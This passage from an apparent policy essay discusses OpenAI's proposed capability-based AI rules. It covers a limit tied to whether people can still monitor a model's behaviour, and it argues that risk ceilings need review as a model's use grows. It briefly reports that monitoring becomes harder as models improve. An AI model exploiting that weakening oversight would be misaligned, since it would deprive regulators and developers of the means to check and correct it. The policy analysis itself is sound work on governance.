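OpenAI's recent proposals combine safeguards with limits on capability, not with a ceiling on risk. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory, "capability-based" national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed capability limits. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does, because it has found that this becomes harder as models improve. An inspector could examine this more directly than the probability of a catastrophe. But OpenAI's published figures on its models' progress come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom.

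None of these combinations deals with growing use unless the regulator also requires a new review when use increases. If risk rises in proportion to use, 25% growth would raise the mean in the example from 0.08% to the 0.1% ceiling. Under a median rule, use could more than triple before the model reached the ceiling. A regulator could approve a model for a stated volume of use and require a new estimate before the developer exceeds it. Developers already track use for billing, so an auditor could check the volume far more easily than the risk. The regulator would also have to count copies that customers run through other companies' cloud services, and it couldn't apply the rule to a model whose weights anyone can download.
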